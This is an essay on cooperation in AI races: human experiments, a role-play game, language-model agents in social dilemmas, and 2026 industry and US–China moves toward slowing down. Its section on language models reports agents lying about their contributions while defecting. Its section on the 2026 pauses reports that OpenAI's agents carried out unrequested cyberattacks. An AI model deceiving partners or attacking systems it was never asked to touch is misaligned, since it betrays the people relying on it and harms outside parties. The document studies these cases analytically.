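The race lasted at least five rounds, and from then on each round had a 20 per cent chance of being the last. The player with the most steps won 100 points, worth 2 pounds, and players who tied got 50 each. But a winner could suffer a setback and lose everything she had earned in the race. The risk of a setback was 10, 60 or 90 per cent, depending on the condition, if she had always chosen Unsafe, and half that if she had chosen it half the time.

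The table shows what a player can expect to earn in a race of nine rounds, the average length under these rules.

| How the two players choose | Maximum risk 10 per cent | Maximum risk 60 per cent | Maximum risk 90 per cent |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Both always Safe | 59 | 59 | 59 |
| Both always Unsafe | 61 | 27 | 7 |
| You always Unsafe, rival always Safe | 109 | 49 | 12 |
| You Unsafe once, rival always Safe | 109 | 103 | 99 |
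| You always Safe, rival always Unsafe | 5 | 5 | 5 |

When the maximum risk is 10 per cent, the race is not a social dilemma, because both players do slightly better if both always choose Unsafe. At the higher risks, both do much better if both always choose Safe. But a player who chooses Unsafe just once while the other always chooses Safe wins the whole prize at little risk, so each is tempted to be slightly more reckless than the other.

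Fernández Domingos and Han preregistered the prediction that people would choose Safe more often when the maximum risk was 90 per cent than when it was 60 per cent. But from the second round on, players chose Unsafe 56 per cent of the time in both conditions. Participants had also chosen one of six gambles before the race, and the riskiness of that gamble did not predict how often they chose Unsafe.

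The researchers added the 10 per cent condition later, and players in it chose Unsafe 64 per cent of the time. In a simple comparison, this was significantly more than in the other two conditions. However, about two-thirds of them were from South Africa, compared with under a quarter of participants in the 60 per cent condition. When the researchers allowed for nationality, age, sex and attitude to risk, the difference was no longer significant.

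They then looked for other patterns in 2,888 choices by 338 people. Players were more likely to choose Unsafe if their rival had just done so. In one model, a rival's Unsafe choice would raise a 50 per cent chance of choosing Unsafe to about 70 per cent. In the model they had registered in advance, which allows for lasting differences between pairs, the link was about half as strong and narrowly missed statistical significance. Some of the link may therefore reflect pairs that were reckless throughout rather than players reacting to each other.

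The evidence for the claim in the paper's title is weaker. After a round in which both players had chosen Safe, a player who was behind was more likely to choose Unsafe, but this was barely significant, and only in the model that also accounted for a player's first choice. After a player had herself chosen Unsafe, the pattern was significantly different and, if anything, reversed. The rules could also produce such an effect without any fear of losing, because only winners can suffer a setback, so a player who expects to lose risks nothing by choosing Unsafe.

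Fernández Domingos and Han also simulated a population of players who always chose Safe, always chose Unsafe, or started with one of these and then copied their rival's last move. The simulation roughly matched the experiment, but it fitted best when earnings had very little influence on which strategies spread, so it only weakly supports the idea that the incentives of the race explain what people did.

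After each round, the players could see each other's choices, earnings, risk and progress. But they could not talk, so the experiment does not show whether they would have agreed to stay Safe. Eisenkopf's pairs, who also saw each other's choices, mostly agreed to stop competing in their first minute of chat. An agreement might be hard to keep near the end, as in other races with a finish line, though these players did not know which round would be the last. Fernández Domingos and Han suggest that later experiments test commitments, monitoring and coordinated slowdowns.

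Each player's risk of a setback also depended only on her own choices. A reckless rival could take the prize from her, but she could avoid setbacks entirely by always choosing Safe. In a collective-risk game, no player can remove the risk alone. The experiment is therefore better evidence about whether competitors cut corners at their own risk than about whether they would risk a disaster that harms everyone.

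### Playing presidents and chief executives

Intelligence Rising is a role-play game about the race to build advanced AI. Its developers began with a free-form exercise, and *Exploring AI Futures Through Role Play* (2019) describes an early version after 30 events. The later version usually has four teams, two playing governments and two playing technology companies. According to Axios' *Seeing the future of AI — through a board game*, a full game takes four to five hours.

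In each turn, a team chooses up to two policy actions and decides what its AI researchers will work on, without knowing what the others have chosen. It can keep either decision secret. A facilitator then decides what happens, often by rolling dice. Each team has its own conditions for winning, but in some outcomes everyone loses. When a team releases an AI system powerful enough to transform society as farming or the steam engine did, a dice roll usually determines whether the system is safe.

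Unlike the players in the online race, these teams negotiate freely. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) reviews 43 games played between September 2020 and July 2024. Few games led to an agreement to slow down or to develop the most advanced AI jointly, and when one did, at least one team usually broke the agreement in secret. Companies often told governments that safety was important while neglecting it themselves. In almost every game, the facilitator asked the team about to release the most advanced system whether it wanted to delay, and no team delayed because of an imminent safety concern.

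Most of these players knew about the dangers. At least 39 of the 43 games included people who worked, or were training to work, in AI development or governance. Five games took place at conferences of the effective altruism movement, whose members tend to be very interested in AI risks. Gruetzemacher and colleagues report that the best endings usually followed cooperation between states or an early pause in development. In most games, then, players who could talk and largely agreed that there was a danger still failed to cooperate.

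The game gives teams several reasons to fail that may not exist outside it. Its designers made AI progress faster than they expected it to be, so that players would take rapid change seriously. After teams sign a treaty, the facilitator privately asks each one whether it wants to comply or defect, which may prompt a team to consider cheating. The game also ends soon after the decisive moves, so a team loses little by breaking its word at that point. Players suffer nothing if the imaginary world ends badly, so they may take risks that a real president would not.

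The facilitators' own views also affect the results. Three people designed the game, ran the sessions, interpreted what players did and wrote the paper. They relied partly on memory because they had filled in a record for only 17 of the 43 games. They also regularly compared notes, so their impressions are not independent. Gruetzemacher and colleagues acknowledge these problems.

Some apparent findings follow from the rules. For example, the facilitator makes a treaty harder to break if the teams have put more effort into verification. If treaties with better verification last longer in the game, this reflects the designers' belief that verification works and is not evidence that it does. The exercise also cannot show how much talk helps, because teams could negotiate in every game.

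Players are also guessing how someone else would behave. Many were more comfortable playing Western governments and companies than Chinese ones, and even Americans found it hard to switch from playing a president of one party to a president of the other. When a team breaks a treaty, its members may be doing what they think a government would do rather than what they would do in its place.

The exercise is more useful for finding possibilities that simpler experiments leave out. Teams in Intelligence Rising often stole research, which was impossible in the online race and could suddenly put the thief level with the leader. The American team faces an election every two turns, or four years of game time, and a change from a Democratic to a Republican president often disrupted earlier agreements. A losing side sometimes attacked the leader to stop it from releasing its system. These are reasonable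 hypotheses about why an agreement between AI developers might fail, and some, such as a change of leader halfway through an agreement, would be easy to test in a laboratory.

### Language models as players

Language models let researchers run hundreds of games cheaply. Slumbers, Leibo and Janssen (2025), in *Using Large Language Models to Simulate Human Behavioural Experiments*, had one model play all five residents of a colony on Mars. Each resident spent time either maintaining the shared life-support systems or pursuing personal goals. Random accidents damaged the systems, and everyone scored zero if the systems failed completely. The researchers told each player how much to care about the others, with instructions ranging from mildly competitive to altruistic.

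Colonies survived in 81 per cent of games in which the residents held a planning meeting every round and in 71 per cent of games without meetings. With 100 games of each kind, a gap that wide would arise by chance about one time in ten. Players spent more time on maintenance when they could talk, and the increase was significant for three of the five characters. But when the most competitive character was the leader, she sometimes told the others that the colony came first while privately planning to contribute as little as possible.

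Other experiments with language models found larger effects. *The Politician, the Liar, and the Obedient Worker* (2026) reports that average cooperation rose from 59 per cent without communication to 92 per cent when agents could talk publicly. With only private messages, it averaged 70 per cent, and one model cooperated less than it had without communication. The paper attributes this to side deals and promises that nobody could enforce. This would fit the human evidence that a public announcement does more than private knowledge. The models differed widely. Grok's cooperation rose from 4.5 to 95 per cent, while Qwen reached only 62 per cent with full communication and sometimes lied while defecting.

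In *Communication Enables Cooperation in LLM Agents* (2025), groups of four different models never cooperated in a stag hunt without communication, but did so 96.7 per cent of the time when each could send one word. The stag hunt is the easiest case for communication, since the players only need to trust each other. The result without communication may not be typical, since *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?* found high cooperation in a stag hunt without any special signals. The same paper found that public goods games were the hardest for its models.

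There are good reasons not to treat these agents as substitutes for people. Slumbers and colleagues compared their simulated players with real ones whom a survey had sorted into four types by cultural outlook. The real types hardly differed in how much they spent on maintenance, but when the model played them from short descriptions, its average spending ranged from 13 to 34 units across types. It seems to have exaggerated the traits described. The model matched people better on how often they took points at the colony's expense. Slumbers and colleagues ran only two of the four tests they consider necessary before using a model in place of people, because they lacked the human data for the others.

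Models can also cooperate for reasons that have little to do with the dilemma. In *Cooperation Without Adaptation*, Huynh, Pham and colleagues (2026) had five models play Milinski's collective-risk game without communicating, in groups of six copies of the same model. They varied the risk of loss from zero to 100 per cent. Human groups had reached the target more often at higher risks, but with four of the five models, each copy gave about 20 units, an equal share of the target, at every risk above zero.

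| Model | Average given when there was no risk, out of 40 | Groups that reached the target, across all risks |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 20.9 | 98 per cent |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 20.0 | 100 per cent |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 0.0 | 70 per cent |
| Qwen3-235B | 18.0 | 2 per cent |
| Grok 4.20 | 37.4 | 100 per cent |

Four models contributed even when there was no risk and contributions benefited no one. Some of them could correctly identify the higher-earning strategy at each risk level, but this hardly changed how much they gave. Telling the models that only their own earnings mattered greatly reduced contributions from three of the four when there was no risk. Whether a model appears generous can therefore depend on a sentence in its instructions.

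Some language models may not understand a game well enough for their choices to mean much. *Humans Are More Diverse* (2026) tested a model's understanding of a simplified AI race. The model recalled the rules correctly 97.4 per cent of the time, but worked out the current state of the race only 37 per cent of the time and calculated expected earnings correctly only 16.7 per cent. More careful reasoning does not necessarily make models more cooperative. *Corrupted by Reasoning* (2025) found that models designed to reason at length before answering become free-riders in public goods games.

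A language model also has no money or reputation at stake, and its training data may include descriptions of the standard experiments. Slumbers and colleagues chose the Mars game partly because little had been written about it. Copies of one model are likely to make the same choices for the same reasons, so a hundred simulated groups provide much less evidence than a hundred groups of different people. The copies are even less like a company, which has investors, employees and rivals inside its own management. A simulation can help researchers choose which experiments to run with people, but a result such as the gap between 71 and 81 per cent should not change anyone's estimate of how much talking would help AI developers.

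The results matter more directly if companies or governments let AI agents negotiate or manage shared resources for them. Huynh and colleagues also mixed different models in the same group. Groups of six Gemini agents always reached the target, but when one Qwen agent replaced a Gemini agent, only 11 of 30 groups did. Qwen usually gave its share for nine rounds and then nothing in the last, and the Gemini agents had not given extra to cover the gap. An agent that cooperates reliably with copies of itself may therefore fail with another company's agent.

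## Which laboratory conditions hold for AI developers and states

In the second half of 2026, the people who run the leading AI companies began talking publicly about slowing down. The more of the experiments' conditions they share, the more we can learn about them from the laboratory results.

### Talk about slowing down in 2026

In May 2023 OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, suggested in *Governance of superintelligence* that developers might agree to limit how fast the most capable systems improve each year. In July 2026, 1,171 employees of AI companies signed a statement, *Pacing the Frontier*, asking the US government to support an international effort to build the tools for such a limit. They wrote that competition discourages every company and country from slowing down alone. John Schulman, chief scientist of Thinking Machines, said he signed because the statement "helps establish common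 knowledge" that companies may need ways to coordinate. Many employees probably already knew that people at rival companies were worried, but the statement let everyone see the signers' names.

On 12 September Anthropic's chief executive went further, proposing three steps in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026). Each company would give outside evaluators the same access as an employee, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on the pace of progress, and governments would then seek an understanding with authoritarian states. Anthropic committed to the first step whatever its rivals did. According to Berkowitz's *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (2026), Elon Musk of SpaceXAI endorsed the essay an hour later, and Sam Altman of OpenAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind endorsed it the same day. Altman also promised to admit evaluators. According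 to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*, Musk added that research was unlikely to slow, though companies could hold back what they developed.

NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026) reports that OpenAI paused the training and evaluation of its most capable models that month for safety and security work, at a "real competitive cost". On 29 September, leaders of five AI developers and the chipmaker Nvidia signed a voluntary accord with President Trump. According to Republic World's *‘Morally Binding’ But Voluntary*, they promised internal controls, a team to check them, an outside auditor and a board committee, and agreed to meet regularly to update safety standards. None of these promises limits the pace of development.

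On 30 November Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, called for a federal law that would include speed limits on AI that improves itself. He also welcomed a hotline for reporting AI incidents, which the US and China had agreed on in September along with further talks. According to UA.News' *A six-week pause and a "cap" on superintelligence* (2026), Anthropic had put off pretraining its next main model, the long first stage in which a model learns from a huge amount of data, by at least six weeks, from November to January. Hours after Amodei's essay, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed industry-wide limits on how far AI may surpass people. Their proposal built on an essay of 22 November by OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, according to News' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026).

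The companies that signed the September accord met Trump's officials on 3 December. They agreed to form an internal team and hire an outside auditor by the end of the year, and to have minimum standards for their internal controls by 31 January 2027, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026).

### Why the pauses may have had other causes

The companies talked and some then paused, but nobody knows what they would have done without talking. A laboratory experiment would have included groups that couldn't talk, for comparison. Comparing companies that endorsed a slowdown with those that didn't would not solve the problem, because each company chose whether to endorse it.

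Events may explain the pauses just as well as talk does. Amodei said he changed his mind because AI had begun to speed up its own development and because a swarm of OpenAI's agents had carried out cyberattacks that nobody had asked for, including on the AI platform Hugging Face. Neither reason was something a rival had said. The attacks also gave OpenAI good reason to stop and check its systems, whatever its rivals were saying.

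Anthropic's delay is no easier to explain. Amodei said no safety incident had caused it. *Same Song, New Ticker*, published in the critical newsletter Tech Trenches, noted that the company had already mentioned a delay of more than a month in a document it filed on 26 October, before selling shares to the public. The essay announcing the delay came out 11 days after the shares began trading. Anthropic may have been responding to its rivals' endorsements in September, taking a precaution it would have taken anyway, or thinking partly of publicity.

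In 2023 several AI companies made voluntary safety commitments to President Biden. Some later reported progress, but according to FedScoop's *Where Biden's voluntary AI commitments go from here*, it was unclear whether they had acted because of the pledge. After the 2024 election, FedScoop asked 16 signatories whether they would keep their commitments, and only some said they would.

### A comparison with a typical experiment

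The record is more useful as a description of the players' circumstances. The table compares these circumstances with those of an experiment in which talk usually works, where a few equal players know the payoffs, talk freely and see what the others do. For the companies, and for the US and China, it shows whether each condition is similar and whether any difference makes cooperation easier or harder.

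| Condition in the experiment | AI companies | The US and China |
| --- | --- | --- |
| There are few players, and nobody can join later | Partly; harder | Resembles; little difference |
| Players talk freely | Partly; harder | Partly; harder |
| Players agree on the payoffs and the size of the risk | Partly; harder | Does not; harder |
| Players know where the danger line lies | Does not; harder | Does not; harder |
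| Players see what the others do | Partly; harder | Does not; harder |
| Players start level | Does not; could go either way | Does not; harder |
| The game repeats with no known last round | Partly; harder | Partly; harder |
| Nobody outside the group enforces promises | Partly; easier | Resembles; little difference |
| There is no prize for coming first | Does not; harder | Does not; harder |
| Each player decides for herself | Does not; could go either way | Does not; harder |

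These are judgements, and the rows do not count equally. A large enough prize or a vague enough danger line could outweigh everything else.

### Companies that can talk but not easily negotiate

Five developers signed the accord, about as many as play in a typical laboratory group. Alberto, in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, argues that two of them, OpenAI and Anthropic, dominate the frontier. But an experimenter decides who plays, while any company with enough money and talent can enter the AI race. A slowdown also gives companies just behind the leaders time to catch up, and a newcomer has made no commitments. In the repeated contest described earlier, each extra player makes restraint harder to sustain.

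In the laboratory, players benefit most from working out together who will give how much, but antitrust law limits what AI companies can say to each other. In the United States, the Sherman Act prohibits agreements that unreasonably restrain trade, and courts are especially strict when competitors agree to produce less. If OpenAI and Anthropic privately agreed to delay their next models by three months each, a customer could argue that this was an agreement to withhold products. The companies could not count on a judge accepting safety as a defence. In 1978 the Supreme Court rejected a similar defence from a society of engineers, which had argued that competitive bidding would endanger the public.

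Amodei concedes that some useful forms of coordination are "legally challenging" and will need government support. Altman said that OpenAI need not wait for an antitrust exemption before working on safety, according to ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026). Both can be right, because a company can slow down or admit evaluators by itself, and rivals can discuss safety standards with less legal risk than how much each will produce. David Sacks, a former Trump official, dared the companies to slow down without waiting for the government.

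The companies therefore communicate mostly by making public statements and then deciding separately, as they did on 12 September. This resembles the experiments in which players could only announce numbers, which helped much less than free conversation. The accord's regular meetings might allow some conversation, but they cover safety standards, not pace.

### What companies know about the danger and about each other

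In most experiments, players learn the payoffs from someone with no stake in the game. AI companies learn about the danger largely from their own tests and from each other. People at these companies agree more than one might expect, since staff from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta all signed the July statement. But rivals may suspect a company of exaggerating the danger. Sacks wrote that if the companies did not slow down voluntarily, he would see their appeals as a bid for "regulatory capture", in which a company gets rules that favour it. According to UA.News, the economist Alex Tabarrok replied that real capture happens slowly and mostly out of sight, while people argue about AI rules in public.

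The companies agree less about what to do than about the danger. Amodei calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", and Musk expects research to continue at full speed. Each company now knows that the others acknowledge a danger, but not how much they would give up to avoid it. A conditional cooperator needs to know both. In Deutchman and colleagues' experiments, common knowledge had only a small effect even though the players knew the threshold.

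Nobody can tell AI developers at what point their work becomes dangerous, and Barrett and Dannenberg's groups failed because their threshold was vague. OpenAI suggests that companies agree on their own thresholds. It would measure a model's progress partly by its perplexity, which reflects how well the model predicts the next piece of text. Before crossing the first threshold, a developer would have to show that it could still monitor its models. But Pachocki acknowledges that companies calculate perplexity in different ways.

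Agreeing on a line also does not establish where the danger begins. Suppose Barrett and Dannenberg's players had agreed to aim for 150 chips while the real threshold stayed somewhere between 100 and 200. Keeping the agreement would have halved the risk of the loss, but each player would still have gained by holding back an expensive chip, so a selfish player would have broken it. Agreed thresholds would mainly clarify what a company has promised, making it easier to notice if the company breaks its word.

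At present it is hard to see what an AI developer is doing. OpenAI said it was making major safety decisions without knowing whether its rivals followed comparable standards. Tech Trenches points out that outsiders saw neither the original start date of Anthropic's training run nor any sign of the new one. In Eisenkopf's laboratory contest, by contrast, each rival saw every point the other spent.

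As in the repeated four-player game described earlier, a delay in noticing makes promises harder to keep. If selfish players in that game need k rounds to notice a free-rider, they can sustain full contributions only if the probability δ of another round satisfies

δᵏ ≥ 0.5.

If players notice a defection only after a delay of six rounds, they can sustain cooperation only when δ, the probability of another round, is at least 0.89. They must then expect about eight more rounds on average, compared with one if they notice at once.

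Embedded evaluators could shorten the delay. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* quotes Amodei as saying that the evaluators can check whether a company follows its stated practices. But the newsletter thezvi argues that the companies, which have intellectual property to protect, have for that reason not given evaluators the full access they promised. The accord provides no common auditor or single testing method, according to Business Standard's *US AI accord*, so reports on two companies may be hard to compare.

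Some statements are more believable because the speaker could be punished for lying. Anthropic mentioned its delay in a document for investors, where a false statement carries legal risk, so the mention was not cheap talk. It gives a rival reason to believe that the delay happened, but not that it will last.

### Racing at an expected loss

Companies could sincerely fear an AI disaster and still race, according to a model in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, a 2026 working paper by Ethan Bueno de Mesquita, Wioletta Dziuda and Mattias Polborn. In the model, companies race to build artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can do a wide range of mental work at least as well as people, and each divides its resources between speed and safety. Being first is worth a great deal, but an unsafe system could cause a disaster that harms every company, including any that dropped out. Companies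 may therefore keep racing even if they expect a net loss from it, since dropping out would not protect them from a rival's disaster (UChicago Harris, 2026).

An example with invented numbers shows how this can happen. Suppose two companies can each race or stop. Winning is worth 100, but in a disaster each company loses 200 and the prize is destroyed. If both race, each is equally likely to win, and the risk of disaster is 40 per cent. If only one races, the risk is 30 per cent. The table shows a company's expected gain or loss.

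| | Rival stops | Rival races |
| --- | --- | --- |
| You stop | 0 | −60 |
| You race | 10 | −50 |

This is a prisoner's dilemma. Both companies race and expect to lose 50, although they would lose nothing if both stopped. But if the risk from a single racing company were 35 per cent, racing alone would be worth −5. A company that trusted its rival to stop would then want to stop too, and the dilemma would become a coordination game. In this example, the change happens at a risk of one-third. Disagreement about the size of the danger can therefore matter as much as distrust, because a promise to stop could persuade a rival who puts the risk at 35 per cent, but would only encourage a rival who puts it at 10 per cent to race.

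Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that a company can sometimes gain by committing to go slower and invest more in safety, because its rivals respond by slowing down too. In a contest with no risk of disaster, committing to spend less can lower a player's earnings. If Ben cuts his spending from 25 to 9 in the lottery contest described earlier, Anna's best reply is to cut hers from 25 to 21, and Ben's expected earnings fall from 25 to 21. In the race to build AI, a company that commits to going slower also reduces its own chance of suffering a disaster, which can make up for falling behind.

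The commitment has to be credible, and most of the promises made in 2026 are not. Anthropic has promised not to use a frontier model for research aimed at making later models more capable until 14 days after training it. But the promise exempts safety work, and Tech Trenches objects that the company itself decides what qualifies. The result is also theoretical, and none of the experiments described so far tested it.

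In the model, a race with more companies is riskier because each puts a larger share of its resources into speed. The model also implies that companies may support regulation for selfish reasons, because a common rule protects them from being undercut by a less careful rival. Their calls for a law are therefore weak evidence of public spirit, but not evidence of bad faith.

The companies release new models often, so in one sense they are playing a repeated game. But if a system could improve itself, the first company to build one might gain a lead that its rivals could never close, leaving them no later round to respond in. OpenAI says it wants many companies to succeed instead of a single winner, according to Mint's *‘People must remain in control of future’*. Amodei proposes a law that would make a developer wait roughly 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to build its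 successors. The wait might keep the game repeated, because a company that broke an agreement could not get as far ahead before the others noticed.

The companies could most easily gain an advantage over laboratory players through enforcement. The accord is voluntary, and according to UA.News, OpenAI's November proposal did not explain what would happen to a company that broke the limits. Amodei wants regulators to have the power to ban the release of dangerous models. In the experiments of Alsobay and colleagues, groups benefited more from being able to punish when they could also chat. If the same holds here, a law and talks between companies would work better together than either would alone.

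### Unequal companies and the people inside them

In the patent race described earlier, a truce is worth more to the follower than to the leader, which suggests that followers would propose it. But in 2026 two leaders, Anthropic and OpenAI, made the main proposals. They may fear a disaster, a risk that the patent race did not include. They may also find new standards easy to meet, since the companies already take some of the measures in the accord, according to WSVN's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development*. In Tavoni and colleagues' unequal groups, players succeeded more often when the rich gave more in the early rounds. Leaders who slow down first could help in the same way, unless their rivals believe the rules are meant to keep them behind.

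A company also consists of many people. In laboratory contests, teams usually spent more when their members talked among themselves, but talk that included the other team reduced spending. The July statement was something like talk between teams, because employees of rival companies signed it. What a company rewards its staff for also matters, as it did in Heine and Riedl's contest. According to UA.News, Anthropic has moved dozens of engineers from making models more capable to work on safety and security, and is moving over 100 more people.

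Investors may discourage caution, however. Anthropic warned them that safety measures could slow its progress compared with competitors and reduce its revenue. Its shares rose about 7 per cent on the day of Amodei's second essay, but Tech Trenches notes that index funds had to buy the shares that day, so the rise is poor evidence that investors welcome caution.

### The United States and China

Two countries matter most, so their situation resembles a two-player game. They need no antitrust exemption to negotiate, and they have a hotline for reporting incidents. But officials normally speak for a government and keep military projects secret, so they cannot talk as freely as players in a laboratory. Reporting incidents over a hotline is also very different from discussing who will slow down and by how much.

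The two governments do not agree on the payoffs. Trump rejected a slowdown, saying "whoever wins AI wins", while the Chinese newspaper Global Times described Amodei's essay as an attempt to hold back China's AI, according to Alberto. The July letter and the September endorsements gave American companies some common knowledge of the danger, but nothing comparable has happened between the governments.

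Amodei ranks possible agreements by difficulty. The easiest would ban a few obviously dangerous uses of AI, such as making biological weapons. An agreement to test models before release would be harder, and a speed limit on AI that improves itself would be harder still. The experiments suggest a reason for this order. Neither country gains much by helping terrorists make a disease, so a ban on that is close to a coordination game. A country that broke a speed limit could gain a decisive lead, so a promise to obey the limit would be much less reliable.

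The countries also start from unequal positions. Amodei wrote that American companies could slow down only by as much as their lead over China, or Chinese developers would overtake them. If the lead were six months, American developers working at half speed would lose it in a year, making six months of progress while Chinese developers made twelve. At three-quarters speed, the lead would last two years. It would last longer if Chinese developers depend partly on learning from American models, since they would then slow down too.

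The American companies are in the position of a team in Goren and Bornstein's game between groups, where peace usually began when one side took a clear, united step. A six-week delay at one company doesn't qualify, because only that company takes part and nobody outside can see it.

Like the poorer players in Tavoni and colleagues' unequal groups, China has little reason to accept an equal slowdown. *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, from the Institute for Law & AI, describes how some people concerned about AI safety want to hold back Chinese development while others want to make a deal. It notes that Amodei proposes both, including limits on selling chips to China. Tighter chip controls could make a truce offer look to Beijing like a way to lock in the American lead.

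Amodei accepts that a deal would be hard to verify, and no authority stands above the two governments to enforce one. They could use trade penalties against each other, as the Montreal Protocol does against countries outside it, but these would be expensive for whichever country imposed them. The countries will deal with each other on trade and arms for decades, which gives both a reason to protect their reputations. However, a new president may not feel bound by an old promise, and Biden's voluntary commitments soon came into doubt after the 2024 election. Leaders must also answer to their own side, and in Milinski's experiment with elected representatives, voters with selfish plans mostly chose candidates with selfish pledges.

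### How far the comparison can be trusted

AI companies face incentives much like those in the laboratory. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues built their model from the economics of these companies and arrived at a similar dilemma. The companies' behaviour in 2026 also looks like that of laboratory players. Rivals endorsed a slowdown within hours, when doing so required almost no sacrifice. They then committed mostly to measures they could take without falling far behind, and asked for a law to cover the rest. The players who promised to cooperate in Dawes's 1977 game agreed just as quickly, and 29 per cent of them defected. Executives and game-show contestants with a lot of money at stake did not behave differently enough from students to suggest that chief executives would be immune to the same temptations.

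In the laboratory, the experimenter fixes the payoffs and the players can only decide how to respond, but companies and governments can change the payoffs by passing laws, admitting inspectors or agreeing on penalties. Cheap talk in an experiment fails if players break their promises, whereas Amodei's essays could succeed even if nobody kept a voluntary promise, provided the essays helped bring about a law. An experiment that measures only whether people keep their word would not detect that effect.

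The comparison may also make success look more certain than it is. Pledges made success more common in Tavoni's experiment, but 7 of the 20 groups that could make them still failed. There is only one group of AI developers, and if it misses a real threshold, it can't start over. Even a change that makes cooperation considerably more likely may leave an unacceptable risk of failure.
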